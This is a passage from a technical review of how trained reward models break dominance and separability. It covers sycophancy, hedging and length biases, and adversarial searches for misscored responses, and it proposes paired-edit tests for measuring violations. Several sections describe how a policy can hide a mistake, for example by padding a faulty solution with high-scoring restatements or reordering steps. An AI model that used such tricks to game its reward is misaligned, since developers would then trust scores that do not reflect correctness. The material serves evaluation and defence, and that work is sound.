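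Researchers examine trained reward models with controlled edits and audits. In a controlled edit, they change one thing about a response or its prompt and measure how the reward changes. If nothing else differs, the edit caused the change in reward. But researchers choose which edits to make, so an error rate on edited responses is poor evidence of how often the same error occurs on ordinary ones. In an audit, they compare a reward model's scores with human labels on existing pairs of responses. This shows how often the two disagree in that dataset, but the responses in a pair usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement.

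### When a correct answer loses

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Four were near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests use questions with a known answer. If two responses differ only in correctness, the correct one dominates.

| Reward model | Right beats wrong, similar length | Right beats wrong, right one padded | Accuracy lost when right answer is hedged | Prefers wrong answer the user suggests | Prefers right answer the user suggests |
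|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen AI (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first two columns come from grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180. It then padded the correct solution to about 480 words.

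Even when the two solutions were similar in length, the four stronger models preferred the wrong one for 15% to 25% of the problems, and DeBERTa did no better than chance. These failures are close to dominance violations, but the language model wrote the two solutions separately, so the wrong one may sometimes be clearer, though few people would think clarity makes up for a wrong result.

Padding the correct solution cost the four stronger models another 8 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias. Whether the extra errors violate dominance depends on the list of attributes. If brevity is a merit, the wrong solution is better in one respect, and preferring it is a bad trade-off. If length doesn't matter, the correct solution dominates. (Some of the drop would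 also be justified if the padding introduced mistakes.)

DeBERTa's score rose 34 points with padding, but this isn't evidence of quality, because padding would probably raise the score of a wrong solution too. The test included no padded wrong solution, so it can't show whether these rewards are separable. Separability would require that, of two solutions, the same one scores higher whether both are short or both are long.

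An edit and an audit can also give different results for length. The Skywork model built on Llama penalised padding, but its reward had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied responses of a standard benchmark. Longer responses often contain more useful content, and a correlation can't separate the effect of that content from the effect of length itself. Part of the correlation may also come from comparing rewards across prompts, since the Bradley-Terry loss only constrains differences in reward within a prompt.

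The sycophancy test in the last two columns gives clearer dominance violations. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions for which a reward model gave its highest reward to the right answer, then added the user's own guess to the prompt. When the guess was wrong, the models gave it a higher reward than the right answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The candidate answers did not change, so the added guess caused the reversals. Agreeing with a false claim is not a merit, so the right answer still dominates.

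Not all of these reversals are sycophancy. A weak reward model gets some questions right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt can make it get them wrong. DeBERTa stopped preferring the right answer about 40% of the time even when the user suggested that answer. The Allen AI model did so only 0.4% of the time, so this instability can't explain why it followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

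The order of the options within a question also affects reward models' accuracy. This differs from the bias of language-model judges toward the first response they see, since a reward model scores each response separately. When the right option moved between positions A and D, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 to 17 points for the four stronger models, depending on the model and dataset, and 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa.

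In another version, the question listed its options in a sentence. On maths questions, the Skywork model built on Llama was 24 percentage points more accurate when the right option came first than when it came last, so it must have preferred a wrong answer on at least 24% of the questions when the right option came last. The same model showed no gap on another dataset, so one figure can't describe a reward model's order bias in general.

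### When a reward is too separable

In the hedging test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They hold that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer.

The last of these comparisons is close to a test of dominance, because both responses give the same wrong answer but the hedged one at least warns the reader. On maths questions, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model scored the plain wrong answer higher more often than not. The exception was the Allen AI model on a set of factual questions, where the hedged version scored higher 63% of the time.

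The models also undervalued hedged right answers. Averaged over the four datasets, each model preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one only 28% to 53% of the time. Directness has little merit in a wrong answer, so this is hard to justify as a trade-off between accuracy and directness.

In the ideal ranking, the plain version is better if the answer is right and worse if it is wrong. Which version is better therefore depends on another attribute, correctness, so the ideal ranking isn't separable. As with the recipe in grams or ounces, no sum of separate scores for each attribute can produce it.

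The trained models are much closer to separable than the ideal is. On maths questions, the Skywork model built on Llama preferred the plain version of almost every right answer and of 99% of wrong ones. It would therefore do well on a test of whether the preference for directness stays the same in every context. But this consistency is a defect, and the additive reward for confidence in the second section shares it.

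To reward directness only in right answers, a reward model must distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fein and colleagues tested for this by adding a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and noting which version got the highest reward. They then checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly itself. The rank correlation ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Skywork model built on Llama. Some models therefore show a little of the required interaction between correctness and confidence, but not enough to outweigh their general tendency to give hedged answers lower reward.

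### Surface changes and familiar styles

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, made surface edits to responses from two safety datasets. They padded responses, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalised or misspelled harmful words. After these edits, ordinary reward models gave the preferred response the higher reward in a smaller share of pairs.

In these tests, a reward model fails when a changed version of the preferred response still deserves to win but scores below the rejected one, or when a changed version of the rejected response scores above the preferred one. Whether a failure violates dominance depends on the original pair. Suppose one response insults the user and the other gives the same information politely. Misspelling the insult adds no merit, so a reward model that now prefers the insulting response violates dominance. But if, in another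 pair, the harmful response answers the question and the harmless one is a refusal, neither dominates, and the failure is a bad trade-off.

Pathmanathan and Huang also search for failures automatically. They generate a response one token at a time with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, they take the few most likely next tokens and choose among them mainly by how much each lowers the reward. This should produce a good response with a low reward. To find the opposite failure, a bad response with a high reward, they start from a language model trained on reversed preferences and steer it toward high rewards. They then use two other language models to check whether the responses are actually good or bad.

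On preferred responses, this search found failures that random edits and edits proposed by a language model missed. It can't measure how common these failures are, because it selects for them. But even rare failures can matter, because training also selects for high rewards.

The evidence on style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten language models was, relative to the other nine, to have produced each of 4,800 responses, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation for each reward model was only about 0.1, but correlations for particular language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variance in the rank order of rewards.

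They interpret this as reward models favouring or penalising the styles of particular language models. But some language models write better answers, so even a perfect reward model would give higher rewards to text in their style. Isolating the effect of style would require rewriting the same content in several styles and comparing the rewards, which this audit does not do.

A reward model can have a proven style bias without violating dominance. If it uses style only to choose between equally good answers, dominance does not constrain the choice. The bias violates dominance when it outweighs one response's real advantage and the other response has no real advantage of its own. A small bias does this only when the real advantage adds little to the reward.

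### Scoring a solution without its question

A reward model could also fail by scoring how a response reads instead of whether it answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using four mathematics reward models trained on whether solutions are correct. The results may therefore not carry over to models trained on human preferences.

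They removed the question and kept the solution. On average, this changed the reward less than removing half of the solution's steps or leaving only the final answer. They then used best-of-n sampling to see whether the reward models could still find good solutions. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of problems.

| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
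|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B (n = 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B (n = 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B (n = 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B (n = 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the first two rows, removing the question lowers the score by at most 0.4 points, but selection adds only 2 to 3 points even with the question. The policy in the last two rows is much weaker, so selection can improve its results more. Without the question, the reward models lose 29% and 23% of that gain. The question therefore matters more than it appears to in the first two rows, although the reward models can do most of their ranking without it.

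Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than they understand the problem. A simpler explanation also fits their results. Solutions to maths problems usually repeat the numbers and say what they are calculating, so a reader can often reconstruct the question and check the arithmetic. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions eliminated the gain for the two Llama models, so these models clearly use a question when they have one.

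In one edit, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in a question with random ones. This makes most of the original solutions wrong, so their rewards should fall. On grade-school problems, this edit changed rewards the most of the three edits to the question, as one would hope. But they report only the size of each change, not whether the reward rose or fell, so the result can't confirm that the reward models responded correctly. For the same reason, we can't tell whether removing sound steps lowered the reward, as an additive rule with positive values would require.

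The study therefore tests neither property directly. A direct test of dominance would compare a solution to the question with an equally coherent solution to a different question. Best-of-n with shuffled questions doesn't include this comparison, because all the candidates answer the wrong question.

### Adding and reordering steps

Process reward models allow a more direct test of composition, because they score each step of a solution and then combine the scores. When the combination is an average, a simple formula gives the effect of extra steps. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, consider a solution with k steps and an average step score of r̄. If someone inserts m steps with an average score of r_ins, the score of the whole changes by

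(m / (k + m)) × (r_ins − r̄)

The score rises exactly when the inserted steps score above the current average. The quality of the solution affects the score only through the step scores. A useful step can therefore lower the score, as in the first section, and a useless step with a high score raises it.

Averaging step scores lets a policy easily hide a mistake. Suppose a faulty solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for an average of 0.7, while a correct solution averages 0.8. If the policy adds six restatements worth 0.95 each to the faulty solution, its average rises to 0.85, above the correct one. The faulty solution is still wrong and is now more repetitive, so ranking it higher violates dominance unless it has some other merit.

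The formula assumes that the inserted steps don't change the scores of the original steps. That is certain only if the inserted steps come at the end, because a process reward model usually reads all the earlier steps when it scores a later one.

Shihab and colleagues tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions to maths problems. A language model had inserted an error into the middle of about half of them. The researchers added redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work, reordered independent steps, or added confident phrases such as "clearly". They then counted the solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

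| Process reward model | Correlation with correctness before edits | Inflated by extra steps | Inflated by reordering | Inflated by confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

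The low figures for RLHFlow are no great achievement, because its scores had little to do with correctness to begin with.

If concision is a merit and the extra steps add nothing, the original solution dominates the inflated one, and each rise in the second column of figures is a dominance violation. But some of the inserted steps check earlier work, which a reader might value even if the result was already right.

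The 10% threshold also distorts the count. A faulty solution that goes from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as inflated, although the change hardly matters. If scores are probabilities, a solution that already scores above 0.91 can never count as inflated, even if the added steps are useless, and developers select solutions from this high-scoring range. The mean score is even less informative, because decreases can offset increases. Extra steps lowered Math-Shepherd's mean score by 0.027 while inflating more than a fifth of the solutions.

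Reordering independent steps doesn't change a solution's quality, so a change in score alone doesn't violate dominance, but a change that lifts a faulty solution above its sound counterpart does. For Math-Shepherd, reordering cut the correlation between score and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229. If half the solutions are sound, and the scores of sound and faulty solutions are normally distributed with the same spread, a random sound solution outscores a random faulty one about 72% of the time before reordering and 63% after.

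Shihab and colleagues explain this loss as noise unrelated to correctness. For that to account for the loss, the variance of the scores would have to rise to about 2.8 times its original level. But they also report that reordering raised the scores of faulty solutions and left those of sound ones roughly unchanged. This shift is related to correctness, and it is more worrying than noise because it systematically favours faulty solutions.

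Their faulty solutions would also suit a direct test of dominance, since each is a correct solution changed by one error and its consequences. But they report correlations over the whole set, not how often a faulty solution outscored its original.

### How often rewards contradict preference labels

Edits can't show how often a reward model goes wrong on ordinary data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited a reward model on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses, in which people had picked the more helpful or the less harmful one. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained this DeBERTa-based model on that dataset and other data. *SEAL* compared it with an earlier version trained only on the other data.

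GPT-4 Turbo first labeled every response for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. The reward was then fitted as the sum of a constant for each prompt and a number, called an imprint, for each feature present. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

So the later model rewards harmlessness on average when the other features are equal. This doesn't show that harmlessness dominates, because the more harmless response could still score lower in many individual pairs. The imprints also don't show that the reward is additive, because the method assumes that it is.

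Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model preferred the response the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, a measure they call alignment resistance. In their abstract, they tie this figure to the parts of the dataset where the language model's labels disagreed with the human's, but they calculated it over all 160,800 pairs. Both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human label in 18% of pairs, and only the later version disagreed in another 8%.

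This 26% is not a rate of dominance violations, because many labels reflect trade-offs and some are probably mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Among the rest, its choice matched the human's on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as the human did, but on only 34% of the pairs that neither version ranked that way.

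If the pairs with a visible difference are spread evenly over the dataset, we can estimate from these figures that the later reward model contradicted the human label on roughly 14% of the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human, and on roughly 54% of those where it disagreed. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from doubtful labels. But the two models could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the human wrong.

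The 14% still includes trade-offs, because one response can be more helpful and the other less harmful. Hollender and Kraiczy describe violations in which a less helpful and more toxic response scores higher. To count these, an audit would have to keep only the pairs in which one response is at least as good on both qualities and better on at least one.

As part of their audit, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but they show that tone alone can determine which response the reward model scores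 higher in some pairs.

A reward model can also contradict a majority because of how developers collect labels. In an experiment in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), most simulated annotators favoured responses from GPT-4 over responses from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on choices between two responses almost always gave GPT-4's responses the higher reward. When each annotator instead picked one of four responses, the reward model tended to rank GPT-3.5's responses higher.

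Vote splitting can produce such a reversal. Suppose 60% of people prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, so an informative answer beats a concise one in a pairwise comparison. If annotators choose among three equally informative answers and one concise one, the informative answers get 20% of the votes each and the concise one gets 40%. Training that extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options then assigns the concise answer twice the strength of each of the others. This violates pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, since 40% of people prefer the concise answer.

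### A reward built from 19 scores

Some developers build a reward from separate scores, which should make dominance and compositionality easier to check. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains that ArmoRM predicts 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network uses the prompt to set each score's weight in the final reward.

For any one prompt, this reward is a weighted sum of the 19 scores, so it is additive in them. If all the weights are positive, it also satisfies dominance over the predicted scores, but not necessarily over the qualities they are named after. If a wrong answer gets a higher correctness score than a right one, that error carries over into the reward.

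An informal audit that was not peer-reviewed tested whether the scores measure what their names describe. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, only one of the 19 scores was higher for the preferred response at least 65% of the time. On a benchmark whose pairs each target a particular skill, 17 of the 19 met that threshold.

The audit then used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The responses in each selected pair differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others. For each quality, the table shows how often the score of the same name favoured the preferred response in Anthropic's data, and how often it favoured the response with the higher human rating in the selected pairs.

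| Score | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2 pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

A score can measure its quality well and still fail to predict an overall preference, so the poor results in the left column don't prove that the scores are inaccurate. In part of Anthropic's data, people chose the less harmful response, which is often a refusal and so less helpful than the other. The audit pooled these pairs with those judged for helpfulness, so an accurate helpfulness score could easily do worse than chance.

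The right column is better evidence of what the scores measure. The verbosity and complexity scores do well, although the complexity figure is based on only 35 pairs. The scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence agree with the human ratings only about two times in three, even when those ratings differ by two points or more. These three attributes matter most to an answer's quality, and they are presumably harder to judge than length.

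The audit also used classifiers to recover each score from the model's internal representation of the response, with 74% to 92% accuracy, and presents this as evidence that the scores encode something real. The evidence is weak because ArmoRM computes each score as a weighted sum of that representation, so a classifier should be able to recover the score regardless of what the score measures.

Several of the scores also barely differ from one another. Across 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the reward can hardly distinguish an answer that is helpful and correct from one that merely looks helpful, however the second network sets the weights. Requiring one answer to dominate another on both scores also adds little to requiring a higher score on one of them.

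Human ratings like those in HelpSteer2 avoid this difficulty because they don't come from the reward model. Researchers can use them to count how often a reward model prefers a response that people rated lower on at least one quality and higher on none. Verbosity would need separate treatment, since a higher verbosity rating is not always better.

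## How to measure violations directly

A laboratory could measure dominance and compositionality more directly than the studies in the previous section did. It would write sets of responses for which it knows in advance how the scores should relate.

### Testing without an answer key

Nobody knows the correct reward for a response, so a tester can't check a reward model's scores one at a time. Software engineers have the same problem with programs whose output is hard to verify. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking such a program's outputs against one another. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter path exists may be impractical, but if the network has no one-way links, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program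 gives two different distances, the tester knows it contains an error without knowing the correct distance.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this idea to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester changes something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and the prediction should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and checked whether sentiment classifiers then rated the tweets as more positive. Google's commercial classifier raised its rating by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa did so in 13.2% of cases, although it had 94.8% accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark.

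Shihab and colleagues tested invariance by editing mathematical solutions in ways that don't change whether they are correct. Measuring dominance requires a directional test.

### A test for dominance

The test has four steps.

1. Take a prompt and a good response, and choose one attribute, such as accuracy.
2. Have a person or a language model write a version that is clearly worse on that attribute but has about the same length, format and tone.
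3. Show both versions to several judges, without the rewards. Keep the pair only if every judge agrees that the chosen attribute got worse and nothing else got better.
4. Score both versions with the reward model. The pair is a violation if the worse version scores at least as high as the better one.

The violation rate is the share of pairs kept in step 3 that are violations. Here is a possible pair for the question "How much paracetamol can I take?"

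- **Better:** "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours."
- **Worse:** "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, and no more than twelve tablets in 24 hours."

The wrong answer allows twelve tablets a day, which could damage the liver; the usual limit is eight. The two answers are equally fluent and almost the same length, and the wrong one is consistent with itself, since two tablets every four hours make twelve a day. A reward model can tell them apart only if it has learned the right dose.

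Matching length is harder when the attribute is completeness, because deleting a useful sentence also shortens the response. Trained reward models respond to length too, so the test would mix the two effects. The editor can avoid this by replacing the sentence with one of similar length that only repeats an earlier point.

For the third step, a laboratory could adapt a prompt from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which has a language model identify what changed, confirm that the named attribute is noticeably weaker, and check that the other attributes are unaffected. A dominance test can relax the last check, because the original still dominates if the edit also weakens another attribute, such as clarity.

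A violation rate near 50% suggests that the reward model is insensitive to the attribute. A rate well above 50% is worse, because it suggests that the model favours the flaw. Evaluators should report each attribute's rate separately, because a reward model that reliably detects rudeness but hardly ever detects wrong doses could still have a respectable average. It also helps to record how highly the worse version scores relative to other responses to the prompt, because violations near the top of the score range do the most damage.

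### How many pairs the test needs

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of finding no violations in n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. With 300 pairs, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. So if a reward model gets all 300 pairs right, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs.

If there are some violations, the approximate 95% margin of error is

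1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For example, 50 violations in 1,000 pairs give a rate of 5%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points.

Both calculations assume independent pairs, but edits of the same response are not independent. If the reward model misses one wrong dose in an answer, it will probably miss others. With m edits per response and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n pairs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten edits and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 357 independent ones, and the margin grows to 2.3 points. For the same number of pairs, using more prompts with fewer edits per response gives a smaller margin.

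### Crossing two parts

To test separability, a laboratory can write two versions of one part of a response and two of another, then combine them into four responses. Suppose a travel answer has a paragraph about a museum, which can be detailed or brief, and a sentence that recommends going there by bus or by tram. A reward model might give these rewards:

| | Bus | Tram |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed museum paragraph** | 3.1 | 1.0 |
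| **Brief museum paragraph** | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The detailed museum paragraph scores 0.7 higher than the brief one when the answer recommends the bus, but 0.3 lower when it recommends the tram. Which version is preferred depends on the transport recommendation, so the reward isn't separable. That dependence is hard to defend, because the choice of transport has nothing to do with how much a visitor wants to know about the museum.

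The two versions of the first part should involve a trade-off, such as one between detail and brevity. If one version were simply better, for example because it alone gave the right opening hours, a flip would also be a dominance violation, so the separability test would add little to the dominance test. To test the strict form of separability, the laboratory can treat several attributes as one part and check whether the preferred trade-off between them changes with the rest of the response.

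Some flips are correct, as with the recipe's units or the plain and hedged answers in the previous section, so judges should compare the same responses. The reward model is at fault if it flips where the judges don't, or doesn't flip where they do.

A count of violations also depends on whether ties are included. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) uses a weak form of separability that only rules out a reversal of strict preference. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues use a reward that is a weighted sum of scores on a list of criteria, but drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. A better score on a minor criterion therefore raises the reward only if the response meets every essential criterion. Otherwise the preference becomes a tie but never reverses, which satisfies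 the weak form of separability and violates the full one. Yu and colleagues chose this rule so that minor merits can't make up for a serious failure.

### The interaction contrast

Flips show only whether the order changes. The same four responses can also show how far the raw reward is from a sum. If a and a′ are the two versions of the first part, and b and b′ are the two versions of the second, the interaction contrast is

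r(a, b) − r(a′, b) − r(a, b′) + r(a′, b′)

This contrast is the advantage of a over a′ when the other part is b, minus its advantage when the other part is b′. If the raw reward is a sum of values for the parts, the two advantages are equal and the contrast is zero. In the museum example, the contrast is 3.1 − 2.4 − 1.0 + 1.3 = 1.0.

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a free constant in each prompt's rewards. All four responses answer the same prompt, so the contrast adds this constant twice and subtracts it twice. The constant therefore cancels, which makes contrasts from different prompts comparable. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the contrast is a change in log-odds. In the example, the reward model predicts that 67% of annotators would choose the detailed paragraph when the answer recommends the bus, but only 43% when it recommends the tram.

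A single contrast is weak evidence because slightly rewording a response also changes its reward. If these changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging over many sets of responses reduces this noise, but the average can be zero even if large positive and negative interactions are common. A laboratory should therefore report the spread of the contrasts as well as their average, and compare that spread with the spread that rewording alone produces.

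A nonzero contrast may also be due only to the scale of the rewards. Suppose the four rewards, in the order of the formula, are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The contrast is 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Their base-2 logarithms, 3, 2, 1 and 0, rank the responses identically but have a contrast of zero. If neither part's preferred version flips, some order-preserving rescaling always makes the contrast zero, so four responses can't rule out that the reward is additive on some scale.

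### A test that uses order alone

With three versions of each part, the order of the rewards can rule out every possible rescaling. The condition to check is called double cancellation:

If r(a₁, b₂) > r(a₂, b₁) and r(a₂, b₃) > r(a₃, b₂), then r(a₁, b₃) > r(a₃, b₁).

Any order that comes from a sum meets this condition, but the table of accuracy and clarity in the first section does not. In the table below, a₁ to a₃ could be three versions of an explanation, and b₁ to b₃ three versions of the example that follows it.

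| | Passes: b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Fails: b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **a₂** | −1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| **a₃** | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

In both halves of the table, 0.5 is greater than −1.1 and 3.0 is greater than 2.4, so if the rewards are ordered like a sum, r(a₁, b₃) must be greater than r(a₃, b₁). In the right half it is smaller, at 1.0 against 1.4, so no values for the explanations and examples could reproduce that order. In the left half it is greater, at 1.4 against 1.0, and the rewards have the same order as a sum in which the explanations are worth 0, 2 and 3.2 and the examples 0, 3 and 4.8. The raw rewards in the left half are still not a sum, because the interaction contrast for the first two rows and columns is 0.5, not 0.

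Psychologists have used this test to check whether answers to test questions fit an additive scale. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer take every combination of three rows and three columns from a table. They exclude combinations in which only one of the first two inequalities holds. If both are reversed, the third must be reversed too, so these combinations still count. They then divide the number of violations by the number of combinations left. They also warn that a table can pass every check and still not be additive.

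Chance alone would produce a fairly low ratio if rewards rise along every row and down every column. Nine responses can be ordered in 42 ways that meet this condition. Double cancellation can be tested in 22 of these orders and fails in six. If all 42 were equally likely, the ratio would be 27%, so a ratio of 20% would be little better than chance.

Noise is a problem here too. The two halves of the table differ only by a swap of two rewards 0.4 apart, and rewording a response could easily cause that. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, faced similar noise in test scores. They simulated additive data and compared the violation rates in the simulations with the rate in their own data. With 250 people, this method often missed departures from additivity, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. A laboratory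 could do the same for a reward model by averaging each reward over several rewordings and then simulating an additive reward with the remaining noise.

### Repeating the test after optimisation

A reward model can pass these tests on responses from an ordinary language model but fail them on responses from a policy trained against it. Yu and colleagues note that scoring errors only add noise when the set of responses is fixed, but a systematic error becomes an incentive in reinforcement learning. The laboratory should train a policy against the reward model, or run best-of-n with a large n, and repeat the tests on the responses this produces. Doing this at several stages of training would show whether the violation rate rises as the policy moves away from its starting point.

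However, optimised responses bias the test. Training has favoured wording that happens to score well, so almost any edit is likely to lower the reward. Suppose a neutral rewording lowers it by 0.8 on average and inserting an error lowers it by 0.9. Only 0.1 of the drop comes from the error, yet the worse version nearly always loses, so the reward model appears to do very well. To avoid this, the laboratory can reword both versions before scoring them, or compare each drop with the drop from a neutral rewording.

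The test can also use errors that the policy made by itself. If the corrected response scores lower than a version that is reworded just as much but keeps the error, the reward model is rewarding the error. This version of the test is more relevant to developers, because training produced the errors.

### Unnatural edits and mistaken judges

In these tests, a reward model might score a response lower because an edit left an awkward sentence, which would make the model look better at detecting errors than it is. Rewording both versions helps here too, because both then show signs of editing. The laboratory can also train a classifier to tell better versions from worse ones with the relevant facts masked. If the classifier succeeds, the versions differ in style and the editing needs improvement.

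The objection is stronger when the violation rate is used to estimate everyday errors, because error rates on edited text are poor evidence about ordinary responses. But dominance applies to unusual text too, and a policy may well start to produce such text during optimisation. The unedited, human-rated pairs in HelpSteer2 are a useful check on the edited pairs.

The judges can also be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes about 561,000 automated tests of this kind on three language models, and 18% of the tests found an apparent failure. When the researchers examined 967 of these failures by hand, they judged only 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit, such as one that misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question and still expected the same answer. Repeating the tests would not have removed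 the false alarms, because they recurred in all ten runs about as often as real failures did (23% against 21%).

Many of the other false alarms arose because software had to decide whether two free-form answers meant the same thing. Reward models avoid that problem because they output numbers, which are trivial to compare. Faulty edits remain a problem, and using several judges solves it only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of edits are faulty, and each judge accepts 20% of the faulty edits and 90% of the sound ones. If three judges err independently, about 0.1% of the pairs they all accept are faulty. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 2.4%, which could be more than the violation rate the laboratory is trying to measure. Language models from one developer probably share many mistakes, so the panel should include models from different developers and some people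 with relevant expertise.

People should also check a random sample of the apparent violations. If the apparent rate is 5% and they confirm 62% of the sample, the real rate is about 3%. Even after confirming a violation, developers don't know what to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test of conventional software can be traced to a specific place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may be spread over billions of parameters.

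### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of items on which the response labelled best gets the highest reward. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, criticises benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 for ignoring calibration, meaning whether the sizes of the scores are trustworthy as well as their order. He thinks this may be one reason benchmark results correlate poorly with the quality of the language models that developers then train. Accuracy also can't reveal an interaction between parts, because the interaction contrast depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

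Accuracy also combines dominance violations with errors about trade-offs. Suppose one response dominates the other in a quarter of a benchmark's pairs, and a reward model gets 90% of all pairs right. Its violation rate on the pairs with a dominating response could be from zero to 40%, depending on how many of its errors fall on them. A benchmark could narrow this range by marking which pairs have a dominating response and reporting accuracy on them separately.

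Gehrmann also cites evidence that a pessimistic summary of a reward model's results predicts the quality of the trained language model better than the average does. If that holds for dominance too, the violation rate on the worst attribute would be more informative than the average rate across attributes.

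## Ways to make a reward model respect the properties

A developer who finds violations can change the rule used to fit the reward model, the comparisons the model is trained on, or the form of the reward function. The developer can also replace the single learned score with several narrower scores combined by a formula.

### Voting rules instead of a summed loss

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss can break unanimity for linear rewards because a better fit on other pairs can outweigh a small error on one. Ge and colleagues rule this out with a method they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The method fills a ranking from the top using each response's Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote.

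1. Find the responses that some linear reward could rank first while also ordering every unanimous pair correctly. Put the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
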